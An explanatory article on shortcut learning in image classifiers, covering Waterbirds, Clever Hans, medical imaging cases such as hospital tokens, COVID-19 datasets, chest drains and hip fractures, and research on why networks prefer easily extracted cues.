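# Shortcut learning in image classifiers: why deep networks rely on spurious cues, and what high resolution changes

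## What is shortcut learning, and when is a correlation spurious?

A neural network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays did well on new scans from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to tell the hospitals apart, in part from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could guess reasonably well whether a patient had pneumonia from the hospital alone.

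Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. A trained model relies on a property that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data, rather than on the evidence its developers had in mind. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) established the term. The paper brought together failures that researchers had discussed under separate names, such as dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect, and used the pneumonia network as one of its opening examples.

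Three variables are enough to state the problem. Let x be the image, y the target (pneumonia or no pneumonia) and a an auxiliary attribute, meaning any property of the image or its origin other than the target, such as the hospital. The core feature is the evidence on which the answer ought to rest, here the signs of infection in the lung. A network in training receives pairs of x and y, and usually nobody has recorded a. If a and y go together in those pairs, a rule that reads a off the image and answers with the y that usually accompanies it will score well. The rule is fragile because the link may be different where the network is put to use:

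P_train(y | a) ≠ P_use(y | a)

A shortcut is a decision rule learned by a model that works on data like the training data but fails when an incidental correlation in that data changes. Such a correlation is called spurious. It is a property of the dataset, which can contain a spurious correlation that a particular model does not rely on.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor instrument for noticing the difference. Suppose one sorts the images into groups, with one group g for each combination of target and attribute. Write p(g) for the group's share of the data and Acc(g) for the share of its images that the model classifies correctly. Then

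average accuracy = Σ p(g) · Acc(g), summed over all groups

worst-group accuracy = min Acc(g), taken over all groups

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training set, where the loss is a numerical penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compare this objective with the worst-group objective, which minimises the highest average loss of any group. The ERM objective does not include the attribute *a*, so it does not discourage a network from using it. It also weights groups by size, so a group with one per cent of the images has one per cent of the weight.

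### The Waterbirds dataset

To study the effect under controlled conditions, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds. They took bird photographs from an existing collection and sorted the species into waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and the like) and landbirds (all the rest). Then they cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a new scene, either an ocean or lake or a bamboo or broadleaf forest. The type of bird is y, the background is a, and the bird itself is the core feature. In the training set 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, gives the sizes of the four groups:

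| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that predicted the type of bird from the background alone would be right on 4,555 of these 4,795 images, or 95%, and wrong on every image in the two small groups. Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird evenly between land and water in the validation and test sets, so the background there gives no information about the bird. Cramér's V, which measures the association between two categorical variables on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.87 for the training set and 0 for the test set.

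Sagawa and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the standard way, starting from pretrained weights. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% in its worst group. Because the test set is balanced and the training set is not, they weighted each group's test accuracy by its share of the training data, so the average describes performance on data like the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that mixture, so getting every one of them wrong would lower the average by only 1.2 points.

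The baseline also depends on the training recipe. In a comparison with more extensive tuning, the standard network scored 97.0% on average and 63.7% in the worst group. When training stopped after a single pass through the data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%, close to what the background-only rule would give. Whether a method improves on standard training on Waterbirds therefore depends a good deal on which standard network it is compared with.

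Sagawa and colleagues assume that each group's images look the same in training and in use, and that only the groups' shares change. Under that assumption, worst-group accuracy is also the lowest average accuracy that any new mixture of the groups could produce. This guarantee covers only the attributes used to define the groups.

### Clever Hans and the nested scheme of decision rules

Psychologists met the same difficulty more than a century ago. Clever Hans was a horse who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof at exhibitions held by his owner, the German schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten. In 1904, a commission of thirteen people found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions, and reported in 1907 that Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. The questioner also had to know the answer.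 The questioner's posture and expression changed involuntarily as the taps approached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping. More of the usual exhibitions would not have shown how Hans did it, because the cue was present every time.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. The outermost set holds every possible rule. The next holds the rules that classify the training images correctly, and the third holds those that also succeed on held-out images from the same distribution (an "i.i.d." test, for independent and identically distributed). The innermost set holds the intended solution, which also works on systematically different images (an "o.o.d." test, for out of distribution). Shortcuts are the rules that pass the i.i.d. test but fail the o.o.d. test.

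In their toy example, a small, fully connected network learns to separate pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: judge by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller) or go by location. The network learned location. It performed very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the arrangement changed. Nothing in the training pictures identified shape as the intended criterion. The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have learned this shortcut.

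The scheme places overfitting in a separate category from shortcut learning. An overfitted rule relies on accidental details of individual training images and fails on new images from the same source, so an ordinary held-out test exposes it. A shortcut passes that test because the held-out images contain the same correlation. The two can occur together. The standard Waterbirds network classified all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but still failed on many new images in its worst group. Its overfitting was concentrated in images with misleading backgrounds, so its average accuracy did not reveal the problem.

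An adversarial example is an image to which someone has made small, computed changes, often invisible to people, to make a model fail. Shortcut learning can make a model fail on unedited images too, as when a network that relies on grass to recognize cows misclassifies a photograph of a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning, because the changes affect patterns that do predict the label in the training data.

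### Drawing the line around "spurious"

In Waterbirds, the background is a spurious cue because the task is to classify the bird. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024), a survey that tries to unify the field's vocabulary, also defines these terms relative to the task. A correlation is spurious if it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. If the task were to classify the birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage would be spurious, even though the images would be the same.

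The survey distinguishes two origins of spurious correlations. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds, so the correlation between waterbirds and water is world-induced. If only the waterbird pictures in a collection carried a photographer's signature, that correlation would be sampling-induced, because it would come from how somebody gathered the data. More careful collection can remove the correlation with the signature, but even a perfectly representative sample would show waterbirds near water more often than landbirds.

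Steinmann and colleagues also object to the definition that Ye and colleagues use, in which a spurious attribute is "non-predictive" of the label and occurs with more than one class. Under that definition, a perfect correlation could not be spurious. Yet a signature on every waterbird picture and no landbird picture would be as irrelevant to ornithology as one on 95% of the waterbird pictures. The objection seems right, but it complicates measurement, because a perfect correlation leaves the minority groups empty and nobody can compute worst-group accuracy for them.

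Medical cases are harder to judge because the same attribute can be legitimate evidence for one use and a shortcut for another. A pacemaker on a chest X-ray is evidence that a patient has had heart trouble, and a patient's age changes the probability of many diseases. A doctor estimating the risk of heart failure should consider both. But a different model might be meant to report only whether the heart and lungs look abnormal in the image, so that the doctor can combine its answer with the patient's recorded history. If that model relied on the pacemaker, the doctor would count the same evidence twice, and the model might miss patients who have not yet been treated.

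Much of the literature leaves the intended use implicit. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found only 12 (4%) that defined spuriousness causally. The others judged correlations by their practical effects, sometimes using several standards at once: whether the correlation generalises to new data (44%), whether it is relevant to the task (36%), whether using it causes harm (28%) and whether a person would use it (18%). The pneumonia network fails all four standards, but other cases can meet some and fail others. Human-likeness is a doubtful requirement for a system meant to detect more than a radiologist can. Generalisation seems a firmer standard, but Bell and Wang point out that researchers rarely say which data a correlation must generalise to. No correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so without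 a stated range of uses, every correlation would count as spurious by this standard.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, but it can still be a sound basis for prediction. A common test of causation is intervention, which means changing one variable to see whether the other changes too. Tidal range and the brightness of the night are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon, and altering the tide would not brighten the sky. The correlation is therefore spurious, but it is stable, and Bell and Wang note that brightness would predict tides reasonably well.

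The moon in this example is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate. Steinmann and colleagues recommend reserving the word for that meaning, since many machine-learning papers use it loosely for the shortcut feature itself. They add that shortcuts can arise without a confounder. For example, if A causes B and B causes C, then A predicts C only as long as nothing else sets B. Adjusting for common causes therefore helps but does not catch every shortcut.

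Another reason not to require that a feature cause the label is that, in diagnosis, the disease usually causes the feature, such as a shadow on the lung. A rule that allowed only causes of y would exclude the lesion as well as the metal token. Researchers who use causal models for prediction tend to require stability instead. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), which deals with text, treats the input as produced by both the label y and the shortcut a, and seeks a predictor whose expected loss stays the same when the association between them changes.

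Ignoring an unstable cue can make a model less accurate when the cue carries real information. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) describe shortcuts as "easy-to-represent but unstable associations" and concentrate on settings where a robust predictor could in principle do as well as any other on data like the training data. Identifying a bird in a clear photograph probably meets that condition, but diagnosing an elderly patient from a blurred X-ray may not. If it doesn't, a model that ignores age loses accuracy at the original hospital but is more reliable elsewhere. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on where the model will be used and how much the link between age and the diagnosis varies between those places, which can't be determined from the training images alone.

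### Pixels, heat maps and test scores

Resolution here means the number of pixels in an image, either originally or after it is resized for a network. Downsampling reduces that number by merging or discarding neighbouring pixels. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) prepares Waterbirds in a typical way, resizing every photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and then keeping the central 224 by 224. Resizing a 2,048 by 2,048 picture to 256 by 256 leaves one pixel for every 64 and shrinks a mark four pixels wide to half a pixel.

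Spatial frequency describes what such a reduction removes. Low frequencies are the slow changes across an image, such as shading and overall layout, and high frequencies are the fast ones, such as edges, fine texture and noise. A row of 256 pixels can represent at most 128 light-dark cycles, so proper downsampling to that width removes anything finer and keeps the coarse structure. The core feature and the auxiliary attribute can each lie in either range. A forest background survives heavy downsampling, but a scanner's noise pattern or a hairline fracture may be lost.

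Researchers often use saliency maps to see what a network responds to. These are heat maps of the image regions that most influenced a prediction, and Grad-CAM is a common method for making them. In one study of COVID-19 radiographs, they helped radiologists notice that a model was responding to image borders and laterality markers. Saliency maps show which regions influenced a prediction but not why, and they are less informative when the cue is spread over the whole image, as a difference in brightness would be. Counterfactual images test more directly whether a prediction depends on a cue. Each is a copy of an image with only one attribute changed, such as a Waterbirds gull moved from the ocean to a forest.

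Researchers use a linear probe to test what information a network holds internally. They freeze the network, take the numbers it computes for each image and train a simple classifier to predict an attribute from them. If the probe can predict which hospital an image came from, the network encodes that information, but its diagnosis may not depend on it.

Medical studies usually report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. A shortcut can raise it considerably. In a hypothetical dataset, two hospitals contribute 1,000 scans each, with pneumonia on 300 scans from the first and 50 from the second. A model that scores every scan from the first hospital above every scan from the second, using no information from the lungs,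 has an AUC of about 0.72. Within either hospital, its AUC is 0.5.

An internal test, which uses held-out data from the training source, would give the 0.72. An external test uses data from a different source, and at a third hospital the same model would have no useful cue. Real external tests are harder to interpret because scanners, patients and labelling habits all change together, and any of them may cause a fall in accuracy. A good external result is also inconclusive if the new hospital shares the old correlation, as may well happen with pacemakers and heart disease. The balanced Waterbirds test avoids both problems by drawing on the same photographs and changing only the link between bird and background. Researchers working with patients can rarely do this.

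## Which visible cues have image classifiers been caught using?

Most well-documented cases come from medicine. Hospitals often record which scanner took an X-ray, how urgent the order was and what treatment the patient had received, so researchers can compare those records with a model's predictions. The cues are often obvious once someone points them out.

### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

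Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained the pneumonia network that had learned to tell hospitals apart. They used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to labels derived from the radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Zech and colleagues shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels and trained a DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both. They kept the Indiana images for external testing. The AUCs were:

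| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored very well on the pooled test, but within either hospital it ranked patients about as well as the network trained there alone. Its advantage came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals, as in the hypothetical two-hospital dataset. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861 on the same test. The drop to 0.815 in Indiana therefore reflects an inflated internal score more than poor performance in Indiana. The jointly trained network had the highest AUC of the three there, although the Indiana estimates are imprecise.

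Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital system directly. It correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. Heat maps showed that the network responded strongly to the corners of the image, where the metal token appears. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that differences in scanning, image processing or file compression could explain this.

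Training at a single hospital may not avoid the problem either. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department without a mistake on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted and with distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

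Zech and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia network uses the hospital of origin by assembling groups of 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals, Mount Sinai and the NIH. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals, keeping the overall rate at 5%. With equal rates at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled internal test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC was 0.641. These results are good evidence that the network used the link between hospital and disease. The evidence that this made it worse in Indiana is weaker, because that test set contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for the two Indiana AUCs overlap.

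Some of the drop in performance between the original hospitals may also come from different patients and a different meaning of "positive". Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted a case as positive when a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

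### COVID-19 images from separate collections

The developers of many early datasets for detecting COVID-19 took all the positive images from one collection and all the negative images from another. Knowing an image's source was therefore enough to determine its label, whereas at Mount Sinai and the NIH, knowing the hospital only changed the odds of pneumonia. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this setup by combining 408 X-rays from an online COVID-19 collection, gathered from publication figures and websites, with 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH.

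DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset that they expected to contain fewer spurious correlations. Its negative images came from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, and its positive images from hospitals in the same regional system. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The networks were almost perfect on held-out images from their own dataset but much worse on the other, even when trained on the single-region dataset. AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other.

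Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted laterality markers (letters or tokens that show left and right), arrows, the image edges and the outline of the heart. As a second check, the researchers trained image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the density of the lungs, as the disease would, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

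Editing one feature at a time gave more direct evidence. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in the network's predicted log odds of COVID-19, a scale on which zero means an even chance. The negative image went from −13.86 to −0.01, or from near certainty that the patient did not have COVID-19 to roughly an even chance. The positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of about 99%. Swapping random patches of the same size had as large an effect in at most 4 of 1,000 trials. In a similar experiment, moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image raised the log odds by about 6.5, though the network still classified the image as negative.

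The researchers also tested whether the size of the DenseNet or the labels in the second dataset could explain the drop in performance on external images. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so the DenseNet's size did not cause it. The second dataset's labels came from laboratory tests, so many of its positive images may have shown no visible disease. However, the drop remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

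DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. They reason that about half of the performance disappeared in external testing, and that some of the remainder could rest on cues present in both datasets, such as the patient's position. This inference is plausible, but they did not measure the contribution directly. They also audited their own reconstructions of the published detectors. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers in the field usually released directions for building a model instead of the trained model, and that the same directions can produce a range of models.

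### Pneumothorax and chest drains

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows clearly on an X-ray. The drain is the cue in this case, and doctors insert it after the diagnosis.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a DenseNet-121 that Zech had trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. He then checked the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found drains in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. Its positive predictive value,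 the share of its positive reports that are correct, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. The network therefore did worse on untreated pneumothoraces, which can be fatal, than on treated ones, which are usually benign.

The difference between the two groups does not prove that the network responds to the tube. Doctors may be more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which would also be easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that classifiers gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains even when the patient had no pneumothorax, which suggests that size is not the whole explanation. Patients with drains may still differ from other patients in ways that show on an X-ray, so removing only the tube from an image would be a cleaner test.

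*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found the same pattern in a classifier trained on CheXpert, another large public collection. The AUC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. The NIH labels may contribute to the problem. Developers extracted them from radiology reports without checking each image, and *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that some positive labels belong to images taken after treatment. If the lung had already re-expanded by then, the drain might be the only sign of the diagnosis left in the image.

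### Hip fractures and hospital routine

A radiologist can notice a drain, but other traces of hospital routine are spread over many records, and reviewing a model's errors by eye may not reveal them. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays, about 3% of which showed a fracture, along with data on the patients and how the hospital had handled them. A network pretrained on everyday photographs converted each X-ray, at 299 by 299 pixels, into 2,048 numbers, which the researchers used to predict fractures and 19 other variables.

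Every variable could be predicted from the image to some extent, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner that took it, 0.79 for whether staff had marked the order as a priority and 0.78 for the fracture itself. Hospital variables such as the scanner, the department and the order's priority predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without the image, and adding the image did not improve this.

Badgeley and colleagues then changed the test set and left the model alone. For each comparison they chose patients without fractures who resembled the fracture patients in more and more respects:

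| Fracture and non-fracture patients matched on | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The final figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than chance once patients with and without fractures were matched. Matching is useful because it weakens the correlations without requiring data from another hospital. However, it covers only recorded variables, and the remaining patients may be harder to tell apart. The result also comes from one rather weak model, whose features were learned from everyday photographs and may have carried little information about fracture lines.

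The researchers repeated the test on a stronger hip-fracture network developed earlier by Gale and colleagues. Its AUC was 0.99 on both randomly selected and matched patients. This test was less demanding because fewer variables were available for matching, but it showed no sign that the network depended on those variables. A model trained on images with many usable shortcuts does not necessarily rely on them.

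Badgeley and colleagues also simulated a doctor who used the weaker model, combining its prediction with the patient's details as though the two were independent evidence. The combination had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model fitted to the image and the patient's details together. Counting the same evidence twice lowered the AUC slightly, but the combination still did better than the patient's details alone, which had an AUC of 0.79.

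### Rulers, skin markings and watermarks

Dermatology images contain spurious cues similar to the chest drain. In ISIC2019, a public collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions, colourful sticking plasters tend to appear beside benign lesions, and rulers and ink markings beside malignant ones. Dermatologists probably measure and mark a lesion more often when it already looks suspicious. A network that responds to the ink would then be relying on the dermatologist's suspicion, and might classify a harmless mole as malignant because somebody had marked it.

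Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (*Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, 2025) looked for spurious cues in several kinds of network, including vision transformers, which are newer than the convolutional networks in the earlier studies. They measured how much each internal unit contributed to a prediction, then searched for unusual groups of units or images. In a ResNet-50 trained to recognise melanoma, they found groups associated with rulers, sticking plasters, hair and a bluish tint. A person still had to decide which were spurious, since an unusual pattern can be a rare but valid sign of disease.

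To measure how visible cues affect accuracy, Pahde and colleagues drew a dark circle, like the edge of a microscope's field of view, on some of the melanoma images and trained a network on the result. The network was much less accurate when they added the circle to test images of every class than when they left the test images clean. The experiment shows that a network can pick up a visible mark and make errors because of it, but it did not measure how many errors the rulers and ink in the original photographs cause.

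The best-known case outside medicine involves photographs of horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which makes a heat map for each image and groups similar maps together. According to Pahde and colleagues, it revealed that photographers' watermarks influenced the detection of horses. The correlation came from how the images were sampled, like the one with the photographer's signature in the waterbird example. The technique works best when a cue appears in roughly the same place in each image. When Pahde and colleagues applied it to skin images, it grouped the images with dark circles together but scattered those with rulers.

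### Chest X-ray models in 2026

Most of these cases are several years old, and the models have changed. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) audited several models, including two foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. The researchers built a tool that edits a real chest X-ray to add a disease while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy. Radiologists judged about 93% of 800 edited images to be realistic. For the six diseases kept in the main tests, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of cases.

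Cooke and colleagues started with X-rays that showed no disease, added one finding and measured how each model's predictions for other diseases changed. If a model judged each disease on its own evidence, those predictions should have changed little. All the models raised some unrelated predictions. Ark+, one of the two foundation models, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. The other foundation model, ElixrB, showed larger rises of 58 to 75 points for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs.

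Some of these increases may be correct. When the researchers asked the editing tool to add fluid to the lungs, it also enlarged the heart in 92% of the images, and edits for the other diseases enlarged it in 35% to 50%. A model that reported an enlarged heart in those images would have been right. But the enlarged hearts would not explain why adding fluid to the lungs changed the predictions for hernia. It is more likely, and Cooke and colleagues favour this explanation, that the models treat signs of general illness as evidence for every disease on their list.

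The audit therefore shows that current models can still confuse a correlated finding with the one they are supposed to report. Its edits added diseases but did not change hospital tokens or chest drains, so it does not show whether the models still depend on those objects. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* provides some evidence about whether newer designs depend on such objects, but from networks the researchers trained themselves.

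### Where the cues come from, and whether they have harmed anyone

The cues fall into four rough groups by origin, and an external test is more likely to expose some of them than others.

| Origin | Examples | Likely result of an external test |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and image processing | Scanner model, inverted black and white | Often exposes the cue, if the new site links its equipment to disease differently |
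| Treatment and care | Chest drains, pacemakers, ink markings, sticking plasters | May miss the cue, because other hospitals treat patients in similar ways |
| Text and symbols | Laterality markers, arrows, watermarks | Often exposes the cue, because styles differ between sources |
| Background and framing | Rulers, image borders, position of the shoulders | Varies; patient position differed in a similar way in both COVID-19 datasets |

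The groups overlap. For example, the metal token is a symbol, but it mattered because it identified a hospital. The correlated diseases in the 2026 audit fit none of the groups, because they are in the patient's body and are legitimate findings themselves.

All of the medical studies used archived images, and none reports that a deployed model harmed a patient. The pneumonia and COVID-19 networks did worse on images from other sources. In the chest drain and hip fracture studies, performance dropped on images from the original source once the researchers separated or matched the patients. The studies of rulers and watermarks showed that these cues influenced predictions, but did not show that they reduced accuracy on real images. When the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) announced the COVID-19 results, it said such models could lead to diagnostic errors if hospitals deployed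 them.

Studies of archived images could hardly have observed harm to patients, so their not reporting any is weak reassurance. The chest drain is the clearest example of how relying on a cue could cause harm. Zech and colleagues describe an emergency department that uses a pneumothorax detector on newly arrived patients, who have no drain because they haven't been treated yet. Without that cue, the detector could miss the condition, even if it had passed an external test on patients already being treated.

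## Why does training pick the easy cue over the reliable one?

A network may rely on a shortcut, such as a hospital token or a forest background, for two reasons. First, the shortcut sometimes predicts the training labels better than the core feature does, so even an ideal learner would use it. Second, because of how networks learn, a network may rely on a shortcut that is easier to extract from the pixels even when the core feature is the better predictor. A different training procedure can help in the second case, but in the first, nothing in the training images shows that the shortcut is the wrong feature to use.

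### When the shortcut is the better predictor

Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes. The auxiliary attribute agrees with the label in 95% of images and the core feature in 90%. Within each class the two are independent, so an image with a misleading attribute is no more likely than any other to have a misleading core feature. The odds that a cue is right are its share of correct images divided by its share of wrong ones, and the logarithm of the odds gives the weight that the cue deserves:

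attribute: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

core feature: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

The best possible rule adds the log-odds of the cues that point to one class and subtracts those of the cues that point to the other. When the two cues agree, the total is 5.14 and the rule is right 99.4% of the time. They disagree in 14% of images. In those images, the attribute's log-odds are larger by 0.75, so the rule follows the attribute and is right 68% of the time. The best rule therefore always predicts the class the attribute points to, and it scores 95%. A rule based on the core feature alone would score 90%.

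At a new site where the attribute agrees with the label only half the time, the same rule scores 50%, while a rule based on the core feature would still score 90%. Collecting more images from the original source would not have helped, because the rule is already the best one for that source.

The core feature still affects the rule's confidence, and it correctly orders many of the images that share an attribute value. The rule's AUC at the new site is therefore 0.70, compared with 0.90 for the core feature alone. Researchers who reported only AUC would see a milder failure than those who reported accuracy. The result also depends on how much core evidence the image contains. Two independent core features, each right 90% of the time, have combined log-odds of 4.39 when they agree. That would be enough to outweigh the attribute, and accuracy at the new site would be 90%.

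The pneumonia network is one example, since the hospital alone predicted the pooled labels better than any of the networks predicted labels within a single hospital. Another is Colored MNIST, a common benchmark in which a network must sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). Its designers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the digits, so shape alone can give at most 75% accuracy. They also coloured the digits red or green. The colour matches the label for 90% of the digits in one training set and 80% in another, but only 10% in the test set.

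In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues trained a standard network on the two training sets together. It scored 23.7% on the test set, while a network trained on greyscale digits scored 73.0%. They present this as an example of a flaw in how networks learn. But if the two training sets are the same size, colour predicts the label correctly in 85% of training examples, and an ideal learner would have relied on it too.

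### When every cue is perfect

Waterbirds is different, because the bird alone determines the label. Once a learner has recognised the bird, the background adds nothing:

P(y | bird, background) = P(y | bird)

An ideal learner would ignore the background, but the standard network often misclassified birds with misleading backgrounds. The statistical reason may still explain some of those errors, because the background does carry information when a bird is too small or blurred to identify easily. Photographs tend to mix the two reasons, so separating them requires artificial data.

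Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, removed the statistical reason for preferring one cue over another. They trained networks on images of simple shapes on a black background, in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images whose cues indicated different classes, such as a small, blue triangle when small, blue and triangular objects had belonged to different classes in training. The network's answer showed which cue it had learned.

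All three types of network (a plain fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer) relied far more on colour than on any other cue. When the researchers scored the answers by colour, accuracy was close to 100%. On every other cue, the fully connected network and the vision transformer scored at the chance level of 33%, while the ResNet also used size, shape and orientation a little, in that order. The ranking hardly changed over ten random starting points. When the researchers left colour out, size became the dominant cue.

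They repeated the test on photographs of faces and found that networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The researchers attribute this to skin colour, which is plausible given the first experiment, although the ethnicity labels also correlate with other facial features. None of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

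Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description of a rule. Earlier theoretical work suggested that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complex ones, so training from a random start would usually end at a simple rule. Scimeca and colleagues report that the preferred cues did have lower estimated complexity, and that the solutions based on them took up much more of the space of possible weights.

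### Predictivity and availability

A network can also learn to rely on the less predictive of two cues. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built artificial data in which they could vary each independently.

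Each example starts from two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. The researchers drew each number from a bell curve centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other, so a larger μ makes the cue more predictive. They then combined the two numbers into a list of 100 input values:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

The vectors w_s and w_c have random directions and length 1, and α_s and α_c are amplification factors. Raising α_s makes the shortcut's contribution to the input larger but does not change how well the shortcut predicts the label, so an ideal learner would be unaffected. The researchers also varied availability by passing a cue through layers of a random network, which makes the cue harder to recover.

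They trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on a 30-by-30 grid of combinations of the two cues. They used the answers to calculate how much more the network relied on the shortcut than on the core feature, then subtracted the same figure for the statistically optimal classifier. The difference, which they call shortcut bias, ranges from −1 to 1.

When each cue predicted the correct label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. In one set of runs, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and amplified 64-fold relative to the core feature, and the bias toward the shortcut grew with the number of layers. Linear networks showed little of this bias, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

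In images, the area an object covers had the same effect as amplification. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each 224 by 224 pixel image and used their colours as the two cues. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied more on the circle even when it was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason networks use them so readily.

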